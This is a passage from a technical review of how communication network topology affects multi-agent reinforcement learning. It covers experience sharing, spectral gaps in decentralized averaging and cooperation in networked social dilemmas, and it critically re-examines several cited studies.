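On the merging paths task, the fully connected group was again significantly less diverse than the groups with a ring, changing pairs or no sharing. The small-world group's diversity peaked at about 1,700 unique records, lower than in the other sparse graphs. These results fit the idea that fast spread closes off alternatives, but diversity alone does not predict success, since the ring group had high diversity and succeeded in only 20% of runs.

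The link between diversity and success is even weaker on the best-of-ten task. The small-world group had the highest group diversity but succeeded in 10% of runs, compared with 60% for the changing graph. A group can collect many different experiences without following the right one far enough. This result is direct evidence against treating diversity as a measure of how well a graph will perform, as Lou and colleagues did when they explained the success of ER graphs in TAPE.

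Conformity, the share of agents that end an evaluation with the same element, does not support the usual explanation either. If fully connected groups fail because everyone settles on the same path, they should have higher conformity. On merging paths, average conformity was between 0.595 and 0.597 in all four sharing groups and among the separate agents. These averages cover all of training, so they could hide an early difference, but a large and lasting one should show up.

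The clearest example of premature agreement comes from a different game. An agent could turn left for an easy reward of 2 or right for a reward of 5 that took more steps. In a fully connected group of 20, some agents found the better path early in training, but the group later settled on the worse one. Ring, small-world and changing groups found the better path at all three sizes tested (6, 10 and 20 agents).

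### The amount and timing of sharing

The four sharing graphs range in density from about 11% of possible links for changing pairs to 100% for the fully connected group. Each neighbour sends a separate batch, so in a group of ten, a fully connected agent receives nine batches for every two that an agent on the ring receives. The graph therefore determines how much outside experience an agent gets, as well as where it comes from.

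The amount of shared experience clearly matters. In the two-path game, fully connected groups of 20 did well when agents shared batches of no more than six records after every episode, but did worse with batches of 36. An agent with 19 neighbours receives 114 records per round in batches of six and 684 in batches of 36. On a ring, where it has two neighbours, it would receive only 72 even in batches of 36. Dividing the batch size by an agent's number of neighbours would give every agent the same amount and show how much of the difference comes from the shape of the graph.

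The timing of sharing also matters. Nisioti and colleagues tested a graph that alternated between having no links and being fully connected. On both deceptive tasks, it worked best when agents spent 100 episodes alone and then 10 fully connected, so dense links did little harm when agents had time to explore between exchanges. This is similar to the collaborate-first, copy-later rule because agents come together only after a period of wider search.

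For the changing pairs, the best schedule depended on the task. Frequent short visits worked best on best-of-ten, where agents benefit from learning about many chains. On merging paths, these visits mixed the group too fast, and frequent long visits did better. The paper gives the visit probability in the main experiments as 0.01 in one place, 0.001 in another and 0.05 in a third, which makes the experiment hard to reproduce. If the probability applies once per episode to the whole group, somebody was away about 9%, 1% or 33% of the time, respectively. Nisioti and colleagues also tuned the visits on merging paths, which gave the changing graph an advantage over the fixed graphs on that task.

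Larger groups helped only when links were sparse. As groups grew to as many as 50 agents, the ring, small-world and changing groups got better at avoiding the local optima on merging paths, while fully connected groups still failed. More pairs also make it less likely that everyone picks the same chain. If two chains are equally attractive, three pairs all pick the same one a quarter of the time, but five pairs do so only one time in 16.

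### What to expect from random graphs

Shortcuts can barely shorten paths among ten agents, as in the earlier example with 12. The small-world group in SAPIENS was therefore mainly a group of medium density.

Evidence about ER graphs comes from simpler models. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) simulates innovation on random networks with different average degrees. As the average degree rises, the group discovers fewer different items but develops them further, and the average payoff is highest at intermediate degrees. Akçakır and colleagues added random links to a line of agents. As density increased, payoffs fell steadily when agents only copied, but rose when they only collaborated.

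The best density also depends on how much the agents differ at the start. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan, 2024) models groups learning to solve tasks. On complex tasks, groups with varied skills beat uniform groups on dense networks but lost to them on sparse ones. SAPIENS agents all had the same design and settings, so they may have needed a sparse graph more than a mixed team would.

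Dense links have another drawback in the economic model of *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024), where people experiment less when they expect to learn from their neighbours. Total information therefore falls as density rises, while welfare peaks at an intermediate density. SAPIENS agents cannot reduce their experimentation in this way because they take random actions at a fixed rate.

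If someone ran SAPIENS on ER and BA graphs, hubs would probably make the largest difference. A hub's buffer would fill mainly with other agents' records, which the hub would pass on to many neighbours. It would therefore work somewhat like a central controller, which should hurt performance on merging paths. A fixed ER graph as sparse as the ring would spread experience more evenly, but it would leave about one agent in ten with no neighbours.

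A sparse ER graph redrawn after every episode, much as TAPE redraws its graph for every update, would be closer to the changing graph that worked best. With an average of one neighbour per agent, each pair would be linked in about one episode out of nine. This rapid mixing would probably suit the best-of-ten task. It could fail on merging paths, as frequent short visits do, because no part of the group would stay separate long enough to develop its own chain.

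## Averaging estimates: how fast each graph reaches agreement

Slow spread can help a group search for something better, but it doesn't help a group that only needs to average its members' noisy estimates. In such a group, neighbours repeatedly average numbers, which may be value estimates, gradients or all the weights of a neural network. The graph determines how many rounds pass before everyone roughly agrees. At equal density, ER and BA graphs reach agreement much faster than a WS graph with few rewired links, although faster agreement does not always mean better learning. Whether ER or BA is faster depends on how much weight the hubs get.

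### The averaging matrix and its spectral gap

In each round, agent i replaces its value xᵢ with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours' values:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The weights form the averaging matrix W. An entry is zero if the two agents have no link, and each row adds up to 1. If each column also adds up to 1, the group's average never changes, so the agents converge on the average of their starting values.

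An eigenvalue of W is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of values. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all agents agree. The second-largest in absolute value, λ, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly. The spectral gap is 1 − λ.

On a ring of 12 agents who give a weight of one third to themselves and to each neighbour, λ = (1 + 2 cos 30°)/3, or about 0.911, so disagreement takes about 25 rounds to fall tenfold. Doubling the ring to 24 agents raises this to about 100 rounds, because the gap between λ and 1 shrinks with the square of the ring's size. In a complete graph of 12 agents with weights of 1/12, disagreement vanishes in one round.

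Adding one shortcut between opposite agents, also with a weight of one third, does not change λ. The ring has two equally slow patterns. In one, values are high on one side of the ring and low on the other, and the second is the same pattern turned by a quarter of the ring. The shortcut quickly evens out one pattern, but it doesn't help with the other because its two ends already have the same value there. A second shortcut at right angles to the first evens out that pattern too. This lowers λ to 0.78, so disagreement falls tenfold in about nine rounds. Two shortcuts placed at random will usually help less.

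### ER, WS and BA at equal density

Banerjee (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics of Semantic Drift in Clinical Multi-Agent Language Model Networks*, computed the gaps of three graphs with 150 agents. Because the graphs differ greatly in density, the table also estimates the gap of an ER graph with the same number of links. For ER graphs that are not too sparse, the gap is roughly 1 − 2√((1 − p)/k), where k is the average degree. This formula reproduces Banerjee's ER figure. The last column assumes Banerjee's update, in which each agent's new value is 10% its own previous value and 90% the unweighted average of its neighbours' values.

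| Graph | Links | Spectral gap | Estimated gap of an ER graph with as many links | Rounds for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, p = 0.15 | About 1,680 | 0.611 | 0.61 | 3 |
| BA, m = 4 | 584 | 0.354 | 0.30 | 6 |
| WS, K = 6, a tenth rewired | 450 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 50 |
| The same lattice without rewiring | 450 | 0.004 | 0.20 | About 620 |

Rewiring about 45 links makes the lattice's gap 12 times as large, but still only a quarter of the gap with fully random links. The BA graph has a slightly larger gap than an ER graph of the same density. About 5% of ER graphs with 584 links, and more than a quarter of those with 450, have an isolated agent, which makes the gap zero.

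The BA result depends on the weights. When every agent takes the plain average of its neighbours, hubs influence many agents at once and the group settles on an average weighted by degree. If the group needs the true average, the usual solution is to give each link a weight of 1/(d + 1), where d is the higher degree of the two agents it connects. An agent whose four neighbours are all hubs with 40 links then keeps 90% of its own value in each round. With these weights, hubs slow agreement, and an ER graph may well be faster.

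### Learning a shared value estimate

Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, used averaging to train teams without a central controller. Each agent has a private reward, and the team wants to maximize the average of all rewards. Every agent has its own critic and its own policy, or actor. Learning repeats three steps:

1. Each agent updates its critic using its own reward.
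2. Each agent replaces its critic's parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.
3. Each agent uses the resulting critic to improve its own policy.

Suppose one agent always earns 6 and another always earns 0. Alone, each would learn the value of its own reward. Averaging their estimates pulls both critics towards 3, the team's average, although neither agent reveals its reward or policy.

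*Multi-agent Natural Actor-critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) explains that the convergence guarantee allows the weight matrix to be random and change at every step, either because links come and go or because agents pick partners at random. The graph has to connect everyone on average over time, not in every round. An ER graph redrawn each round meets this condition for any p above zero, but a fixed ER graph with an isolated agent never does. The weights must also preserve the group's average in expectation, and the proofs assume critics that are linear in fixed features, which excludes deep networks.

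The graph does affect how far apart the critics are during training. *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022) splits a critic's error into its distance from the group's average critic and that average's distance from the best possible critic. Only the first part depends directly on the graph. If private rewards add at most δ to the disagreement in each round and averaging then multiplies the total by λ, disagreement settles at no more than λδ/(1 − λ). This limit is about 10δ on the ring of 12, 3.6δ with the two shortcuts and zero in the complete graph. Because δ shrinks with the learning rate, a group whose graph has a λ close to 1 can still agree closely if its learning rate is low enough.

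*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies the same averaging step to deep critics, with each agent training on its own stored experience. The guarantees for the linear case do not apply here, because averaging the weights of two neural networks is not the same as averaging their predictions. The averaged network can perform badly if corresponding units have learned different roles in the two networks.

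### Why the spectral gap predicts learning poorly

Decentralized gradient descent applies this averaging to a whole model. Each worker has its own copy, takes a gradient step on its own data and then averages its weights with its neighbours'. Standard theory requires a smaller learning rate when the spectral gap is smaller, so it predicts that workers on a very large ring will barely learn.

In *Beyond spectral gap*, Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2022) found the opposite when all workers drew from the same data. On a simple test problem, larger rings learned faster, up to a limit, although their gap approached zero. They then trained an image classifier with 32 workers on many graphs, tuning the learning rate for each. A star, in which one worker is linked to all the others, has a gap of 0.031, compared with 0.013 for a ring. But the star trained worse and could not use large learning rates.

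The gap describes how long it takes to remove the last disagreement across the whole graph. During training, workers add new noise at every step, and the more of it they average away, the larger the learning rate they can use. They do not need to agree with distant workers for this. Vogels and colleagues therefore measure a graph by its effective number of neighbours. They imagine workers who add fresh noise each round while old noise fades, and compare the variance without averaging to the variance with it:

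effective neighbours = [1/(1 − γ)] / [(1/n) Σᵢ λᵢ²/(1 − γλᵢ²)]

The sum runs over all eigenvalues of W, and γ measures how long old noise stays relevant. At γ = 0 only direct neighbours help, so a ring scores 3 (the worker and its two neighbours). As γ approaches 1, the score of every connected graph approaches n.

In the image experiment, the measure fitted best with γ = 0.951 and then explained the ranking of the graphs much better than the gap did. At that value, the ring of 32 has about 8.9 effective neighbours, but a star with weights of 1/32 on its links has only 2.3. Each outer worker in the star gives its own model a weight of 31/32 in every round, so it gets little help from the others. A ring of 12 has 8.1 effective neighbours, nearly as many as the ring of 32, which is consistent with larger rings helping only up to a limit.

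The star is an extreme case of a hub, so this is a reason to expect BA graphs to perform worse than ER graphs of equal density when the weights must preserve the average. The inference rests on 32 workers around a single hub and assumes shared data. When agents have private rewards, as in networked actor-critic learning, each agent's updates pull towards a different answer, so agreement across the whole graph matters more.

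### Spreading credit instead of estimates

Rashwan and colleagues use a closely related matrix to divide rewards along an influence graph. With each step of delay, credit spreads between neighbours like a random walk. Fast mixing is a disadvantage here, because repeated division gradually removes the information about which agent earned what. In a complete graph, every agent gets an equal share after one step, and the method reduces to an ordinary critic for the whole team.

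On a firefighting task with 5,000 agents and random links between firefighters and homes, the method reduced the average fire level to 2.64. A critic that summed direct neighbours' rewards reached 2.71, and one that used the team's reward reached 2.98. Rashwan and colleagues also tested a graph-colouring task, in which agents choose as many colours as possible while avoiding their neighbours' choices. They used ER graphs of 5,000 agents with an average degree of 3, and BA graphs of 1,000 agents with m = 3. Two wireless power tasks used 10 to 50 agents in geometric graphs, which link nearby agents. The method did best on all three families.

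Its lead was smaller on BA graphs. Rashwan and colleagues suggest that hubs make neighbourhoods overlap, which makes it harder to keep credit local. That fits the argument about mixing, but the BA graphs also had twice the average degree, which would speed up mixing even without hubs.

A more unusual result is that policies trained on ER graphs scored higher on BA graphs than policies trained on BA graphs did. Rashwan and colleagues think hubs may dominate training on BA graphs and make the gradients noisier. Graph size may also explain the result, because each ER training graph had 5,000 agents for the shared policy to learn from and each BA training graph had only 1,000. Training on ER and BA graphs of the same size would help separate these explanations.

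### Designed graphs against random ones

A network may not need random links to spread information quickly. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places agents on a ring and links each to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead. In the one-peer version, agents use only one of these distances at a time and cycle through them.

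When the number of agents n is a power of two, the one-peer schedule gives every agent the exact average in log₂ n rounds. Suppose four agents hold 0, 4, 8 and 12. Averaging with the agent one place ahead gives 2, 6, 10 and 6, and averaging with the agent two places ahead then gives everyone 6. With 32 agents, the schedule takes five rounds, while the ring needs about 180 to reduce disagreement tenfold. The graph used in the second round of the example is disconnected, so its spectral gap is zero. This is another case where the gap of a single graph is a poor guide to how fast agents reach agreement.

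Li and colleagues tested exponential graphs with agents that send each other learned messages as they decide when to inspect and repair parts of a structure. Their random baseline, which they call ER, gives every agent exactly K incoming links, so it is closer to a random regular graph than to an Erdős–Rényi graph. The table shows average scores over five runs, as a percentage relative to expert-designed rules. The larger budget is six links per agent in teams of 50 and seven in teams of 100.

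| Task | Agents | Random, 1 link | Exponential, 1 link | Random, 6–7 links | Exponential, 6–7 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent damage | 50 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 28.3 |
| Correlated damage | 50 | 34.6 | 43.8 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| Offshore wind farm | 50 | 63.0 | 64.7 | 61.7 | 65.2 |
| Independent damage | 100 | 21.9 | 27.3 | 18.4 | 27.8 |
| Correlated damage | 100 | −65.1 | 19.2 | 9.8 | 17.3 |
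| Offshore wind farm | 100 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 66.2 |

The exponential graph did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the random graph did better on the larger wind farm with one link. Most of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but the direction is consistent. One possible reason is that the exponential graph spreads listeners evenly. With one incoming link per agent, every agent in it has exactly one listener, while about 37% of agents in a random graph have none.

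Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Topology-Aware Pairwise Scoring for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents choose among the exponential graph's links. Their method, SOPS, scores each possible link from the current states of the two agents and keeps the useful ones. In a battle between teams of 100, SOPS won 98% of games, compared with 93% for the one-peer graph and 67% for the full exponential graph. On the repair tasks, it led by one or two points in most cases, with three runs per method.

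Deng and colleagues did not include random graphs in these task experiments, but they did simulate how fast a message spreads in exponential and ER graphs. They chose ER for comparison because of the TAPE results, and found that exponential graphs were faster. A simple count suggests the opposite for graphs with the same number of links. Among 1,024 agents with 10 outgoing links each, a message in the exponential graph reaches 386 agents within four rounds, those whose distance from the sender is a sum of at most four different powers of two. In a random graph, it would reach over 99% of agents, because few routes lead to the same agent. The ER graphs in the simulation may have had fewer links than the exponential graphs. Deng and colleagues limited how many neighbours an agent could contact per round, but such a limit adds no links to a sparse ER graph.

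The exponential design has a clearer advantage when each agent can send only one message per round. The number of informed agents can then at most double each round, so reaching all 1,024 agents takes at least 10 rounds. The one-peer schedule takes exactly 10, while sending to random agents takes about 17 because some messages go to agents that already have the information.

Luo and Shao (2026), in *Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies*, use reinforcement learning to choose link distances that minimize the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart. They report that information spreads faster than with powers of two, Fibonacci numbers or primes. But all these graphs repeat the same few jumps around a ring, and the order of the jumps doesn't affect where a message ends up. With 1,000 agents and four links each, no choice of distances can connect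 every pair in fewer than 22 steps, while a random regular graph of the same density needs about ten.

### Do BA and WS graphs prevent agreement?

Banerjee makes a much stronger claim about random graphs, but the simulation does not support it. According to Banerjee, BA and WS structure would permanently prevent agreement and amplify errors in networks of language models that discuss medical diagnoses, so designers should prefer links spread as evenly as in an ER graph.

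Each agent in this setup holds a single number, and no language models exchange text. In every round, each agent averages its number with its neighbours' numbers and adds fresh random noise. Without the noise, the agents would reach agreement on all three graphs, with disagreement falling tenfold every 3, 6 or 50 rounds, depending on the graph, as in the earlier table. With the noise, they cannot fully agree even on a complete graph, because each agent receives a different error after every round of averaging.

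The variance between agents started at 0.0101 in all three groups. After 50 rounds it was 0.0109 on the ER graph, 0.0124 on the BA graph and 0.0153 on the WS graph. It would have reached about 0.51 if the agents had never communicated, so even the WS group removed about 97% of the disagreement that the noise would have caused. Banerjee describes the WS group's 52% increase as a catastrophic amplification, although its variance was levelling off, having already reached 0.0143 after 25 rounds. The ER graph also had about three times as many links as the BA graph and nearly four times as many as the WS graph, which by itself would give it an advantage.

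Banerjee's most alarming figure, a 53% loss of similarity to the correct diagnosis, comes from adding strong noise to a medical language model's numerical representation of text. Banerjee reports this loss by noise level, not by graph. The simulation also uses the same number for an agent's closeness to the correct diagnosis and for the amount of noise added to its representation, so a more accurate agent gets more noise. Banerjee acknowledges that the simulation cannot fully capture how language models make errors in conversation.

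The noise also moves the group's average, and nothing in the update pulls it back towards the truth. This is a real problem in the simulation, and the variance between agents does not measure it. If all 150 agents count equally, the variance of the group's average grows by 0.01/150 per round, however well connected they are. Under Banerjee's update it grows faster on a BA graph, because the hubs' errors count for more.

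## Playing against neighbours: cooperation in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, an agent can gain by making a neighbour worse off, which no agent did in the groups described so far. Linked agents now play a game against each other, and an agent cooperates by giving up some of its own reward so that the other benefits.

In many simulations of social dilemmas, agents cooperate more on scale-free graphs, because hubs can sustain cooperation. But hubs have this effect only if agents copy neighbours who earn more in total. Agents that learn from their own rewards seem to respond mainly to how many neighbours they have. The main experiment that trained such agents on random (ER), small-world (WS) and scale-free (BA) graphs can't be used to rank the three families, because its ER graphs were far denser than the others.

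### The Prisoner's Dilemma on a graph

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates, which costs it c and gives the other player b, or defects, which costs and gives nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, a player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4 | −1 |
| Player defects | 5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors earn nothing, while two cooperators earn 4 each.

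If everyone plays against everyone, cooperators and defectors face nearly the same opponents, so defectors earn higher payoffs. On a sparse graph, cooperators can form clusters in which they mostly play each other. This effect is usually called network reciprocity, including in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*.

Suppose a block of cooperators on a ring borders a block of defectors, and everyone plays both neighbours. The cooperator at the border earns 4 − 1 = 3, and the defector next to it earns 5. But away from the border, each cooperator earns 8 and each defector earns 0.

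Whether the cluster grows depends on how strategies spread. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) compares three updating rules. Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to replace it with a copy of themselves. Those who earn more have better odds. If the border cooperator dies, a cooperator earning 8 competes against a defector earning 5. If the border defector dies, a cooperator earning 3 competes against a defector earning 0. Cooperators have the better odds in both cases, so the cluster tends to grow.

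For general b and c, both comparisons favour cooperators exactly when b/c is above 2, the number of neighbours on a ring. This is a special case of a rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues found. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* summarizes the rule as saying that cooperation prevails on a graph where everyone has k neighbours if b/c > k. If agents can also keep their own strategy when they compare themselves with their neighbours, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2.

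Under birth-death updating, successful agents reproduce first and then replace a random neighbour. The border defector, with a payoff of 5, now competes directly with the border cooperator, with a payoff of 3, and defection wins for any b and c.

Under the rule, density matters more than the type of graph. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024), the threshold for b/c on large graphs with unequal degrees is about the average degree if all agents update equally often. ER, WS and BA graphs of equal density should then have similar thresholds. The threshold falls if well-connected agents update less often than their neighbours, so that hubs keep their strategies for longer.

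### What happens at a hub

Santos and Pacheco (2005) made the best-known case for scale-free graphs in *Scale-free Networks Provide a Unifying Framework for the Emergence of Cooperation*. In their simulations, each agent plays all its neighbours and adds up its earnings. It then picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies its strategy with a probability that rises with the difference in earnings. Cooperation became the dominant strategy on BA graphs across the whole range of payoffs they tried.

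Hubs matter because they play more games. In a simplified version of the dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.5, and everything else earns 0. A cooperating hub with 40 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 20. A defector with four neighbours earns at most 6, so it may copy the hub, but the hub will never copy the defector. As more neighbours cooperate, the hub's earnings rise towards 40.

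A defecting hub earns even more at first, with a payoff of 30. But its neighbours copy its defection, so its payoff falls towards zero. Eventually a cooperating neighbour with other partners earns more, and the hub may switch to cooperating. Hubs therefore tend to keep cooperating but not to keep defecting. In BA graphs, hubs are also often linked to each other and can support each other's cooperation.

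A hub in this example wins because it has many links, though it plays no better than anyone else. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, tested the effect of adding a maintenance cost for each link. With a cost h per link, the cooperating hub above earns 20 − 40h and the small defector earns 6 − 4h. The hub earns less than the defector once h exceeds about 0.39.

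Masuda's simulations compared BA graphs with random regular graphs, with 5,000 agents and an average of eight neighbours in both. The cost made no difference on the regular graphs, because everyone paid the same. On BA graphs there were three ranges:

- Below 0.24, hubs earned most and BA graphs strongly favoured cooperation.
- Between 0.24 and about 2, agents with few links earned more and hubs copied them. At h = 0.3, BA graphs were still ahead if the temptation to defect was small, but at h = 1 they had no advantage left.
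- Above 2, poorly connected agents kept their starting strategies for a very long time, in some cases over 300,000 generations. BA graphs looked good after 5,000 generations only because half the agents had started as cooperators and few had changed.

Masuda also points out that when each link reduces an agent's payoff only slightly, ER graphs promote cooperation too, though less than BA graphs. This fits the moderately unequal degrees of ER graphs.

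The rule for contributions can also favour hubs. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (2009), scale-free graphs helped cooperation far more when each cooperator split one fixed contribution among its neighbours than when it made a full contribution to each game. Under the first rule, a hub gives less to each neighbour but no more in total than any other cooperator.

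The updating rule can also change the ranking of the network families. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* (2005) found that results on BA graphs depended strongly on the rule. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (2014), Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues used a different rule from Santos and Pacheco and found that random and small-world graphs could support more cooperation than scale-free ones.

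### Experiments with people

In 2012, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested the models' prediction that people would cooperate much more on uneven networks than on lattices. They placed 625 people on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 per neighbour, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and everything else paid 0. Cooperation settled at similar levels on both networks. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that people cooperated 36.8% of the time on the lattice and 40.5% on the uneven network.

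Keeping the same neighbours also made little difference. When the experimenters redrew the links every round, cooperation was 29% if each player had as many neighbours as in the lattice and 32% if the number varied between players. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 people who played on square lattices or in a structure that changed after every interaction, and noted that such experiments produce far less cooperation than theoretical models predict.

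One reason is that people don't simply copy whoever earns most. In the 2012 experiment, people's choices depended on whether they had just cooperated themselves and on how many of their neighbours had.

The way payoffs were displayed may also have affected the result. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the same protocol with language models and showed each model its neighbours' payoffs, each divided by that neighbour's number of links. If the human players also saw these averages, they could not tell that a hub had earned a large total. The human experiment would then be good evidence about people who see average payoffs, but a weak test of the mechanism that Santos and Pacheco proposed.

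### Learning from one's own reward

A reinforcement learner compares the rewards that followed its own actions, rather than comparing its earnings with a neighbour's. In the earlier example, the hub earns 20 by cooperating and 30 by defecting against the same neighbours. An agent that copies will keep cooperating as long as no neighbour earns more than 20, but a learner that tries both actions will discover that defecting earns more.

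Cooperation can therefore benefit such a learner only if its neighbours respond to its actions. The simplest response is tit-for-tat, in which a neighbour copies the learner's last action. Having many neighbours does not make such responses more likely, and may weaken their effect, because the learner meets each neighbour less often.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested 32 deep Q-learners on 100 graphs from each of the three families. Each agent had its own neural network and, in every round, played a randomly chosen neighbour after seeing only that neighbour's last action. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, and agents acted at random 5% of the time. After 100,000 rounds, Son and colleagues measured the share of games in the last 100 rounds in which both players defected.

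| Family | Setting varied | Average number of neighbours | Share of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | p from 0.1 to 1 | 3.1 to 31 | Complete in most runs with p above 0.2; above 0.8 in all but one run with path length below 2.5 |
| WS | Rewiring probability from 0 to 1 | 4 | Below 0.6 with path length above 3.5; up to more than 0.9 with path length below 3 |
| BA | m from 1 to 4 | 1.9 to 7.0 | At most 0.6 with path length above 3; above 0.8 in many runs with path length below 2.5, where m was 3 or 4 |

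Shorter paths went with more defection in every family. On ER and BA graphs, so did higher density.

### Family or density?

Since Son and colleagues drew the link probability p uniformly between 0.1 and 1, about nine in ten ER graphs had p above 0.2. The average ER agent had 17 neighbours, compared with about four in the other two families. The high defection on ER graphs is therefore mostly a result about dense graphs.

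A comparison at equal density would use BA graphs with m = 2 (60 links), the WS graphs (64 links) and ER graphs with p near 0.125 (62 links on average). The experiment already includes about 25 such BA graphs and all the WS graphs, but only about three ER graphs with p between 0.11 and 0.14. The code is public, so running more sparse ER graphs would be an easy way to rank the three network types at equal density.

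Son and colleagues explain the effect of density through the discount factor, the weight a learner gives to the next reward relative to the current one. At the discount factor they use, 0.99, always cooperating against a tit-for-tat player is worth 20, while always defecting is worth −19.5. At 0.2, the two strategies are worth the same. They argue that having more neighbours works like lowering the discount factor, because the next opponent is less likely to play the same strategy as the last one.

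This argument suggests a rough threshold of five neighbours. If an agent with k neighbours meets the same one again in one of every k encounters, the effective discount factor is about 0.99/k, which drops below 0.2 when k is five. The results fit this quite well. Defection took over on ER graphs above about six neighbours, and the BA graphs with many runs above 0.8 averaged 5.4 and 7.0 neighbours. The rule b/c > k also gives a limit of five when the benefit is five times the cost, although Ohtsuki and colleagues derived it for agents that don't learn from rewards. Repeating the experiment with a benefit of ten times the cost would show whether the threshold moves to about ten neighbours.

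The explanation has a problem, however. An agent sees its opponent's last action but not its own. If it defects against a tit-for-tat player, the punishment comes one encounter later, when the agent sees the same thing as if it had cooperated. Its learning rule looks only one step ahead, so the agent can hardly connect the punishment with the defection. The agents did cooperate on sparse graphs, so something else must help them, perhaps their tendency to repeat an action for a while.

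Density also can't explain the WS results, because every WS graph had 64 links. Son and colleagues attribute the rise in defection to shorter paths, along which a defecting strategy spreads faster. But rewiring also breaks up clusters and makes degrees less equal, and either change might harm cooperation. With only 32 agents, path length, clustering and degree inequality all change over much the same range of rewiring.

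Fitzgerald and Tagliabue (2020), in *On The Plurality of Graphs*, came closer to matching density. They trained 16 agents on each type of graph and aimed for 32 links. By their formulas, the scale-free (BA) graph had 28 links, the random (ER) graph 30 on average and the small-world (WS) graph 32. Agents on BA graphs learned fastest and reached the highest reward, so extra links can't explain the result. But the task was to describe an image so that a partner could pick it out, and both partners wanted the same outcome, so neither was tempted to defect. The study also used only three random seeds, and it does not show that hubs help in a dilemma.

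### Choosing partners

Agents in a dense group can cooperate if they choose whom to play. Son and colleagues tested this on fully connected groups of 32, where random matching had led to defection. Each agent trained a second neural network that scored the other 31 agents from their recent actions and picked one to play. The researchers ran each setting 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

Mutual cooperation became common regardless of how much of their partners' history the agents saw. Partner choice acts a little like a sparse graph here, since agents end up playing fewer opponents. But the agents choose these opponents themselves and can avoid defectors.

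Seeing more of a partner's history sometimes slowed cooperation. Cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw only a partner's last action, but peaked only after about 100,000 rounds when they saw the last five or ten. A longer record lets a defector tell unconditional cooperators from agents that retaliate, so it can keep finding agents to exploit until most cooperators have learned to retaliate.

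Showing agents their partner's identity did more harm. With only one past action visible, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% and then fell to 20% and below. Son and colleagues explain that a defector needs to learn to exploit only the partner it picks, whereas a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against many agents. With five or ten past actions visible, agents relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation recovered to above 50%.

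All these runs used fully connected graphs, so they don't show how partner choice would work on ER, WS or BA graphs. A hub would have many possible partners, but an agent with two neighbours could do little to avoid a defector. If agents can also replace their links, the graph changes. In the evolutionary model of *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006), this rewiring helped cooperation and made degrees more unequal.

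### One policy for all agents

Son and colleagues gave every agent its own neural network, but many systems train a single policy for all agents to save data. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 900 agents that shared one deep Q-network. Each agent saw its own last action and those of its four neighbours. The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, even when the researchers tested all policies with the same low level of randomness. The network's estimated values for cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were almost equal.

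Weng and Lee then compared four graphs in which agents had an average of four neighbours, using 30 random seeds for each. Results on a square grid, a modular regular graph and a random regular graph were nearly identical. Cooperation on these graphs was fairly high with little exploration and fell as exploration increased. On a small-world graph, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

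Weng and Lee write in their abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation, but cooperation did as well on the random regular graph as on the grid. They attribute the small-world graph's failure to long-range links, yet a random regular graph consists almost entirely of such links. Its average path length at this size is about 6, compared with 15 on the grid.

It makes sense that path length had no effect, because the agents share a policy. Every update to that policy reaches all agents at once, so a strategy doesn't need to spread from neighbour to neighbour. The mechanism that Son and colleagues propose for WS graphs therefore can't operate here.

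Differences in the number of neighbours may explain the small-world result better. Rewiring leaves the average at four but gives some agents more and others fewer. At a rewiring probability of 0.1, about 30% of agents would have more or fewer than four neighbours. The neural network has exactly four inputs for neighbours' actions, and Weng and Lee do not explain how they handled agents with three or five. They code cooperation as 0, so if the program filled an empty input with 0, a missing neighbour would look like a cooperator. Running the test on a small-world graph where every agent has four neighbours would show whether shortcuts or unequal numbers of neighbours cause the problem.

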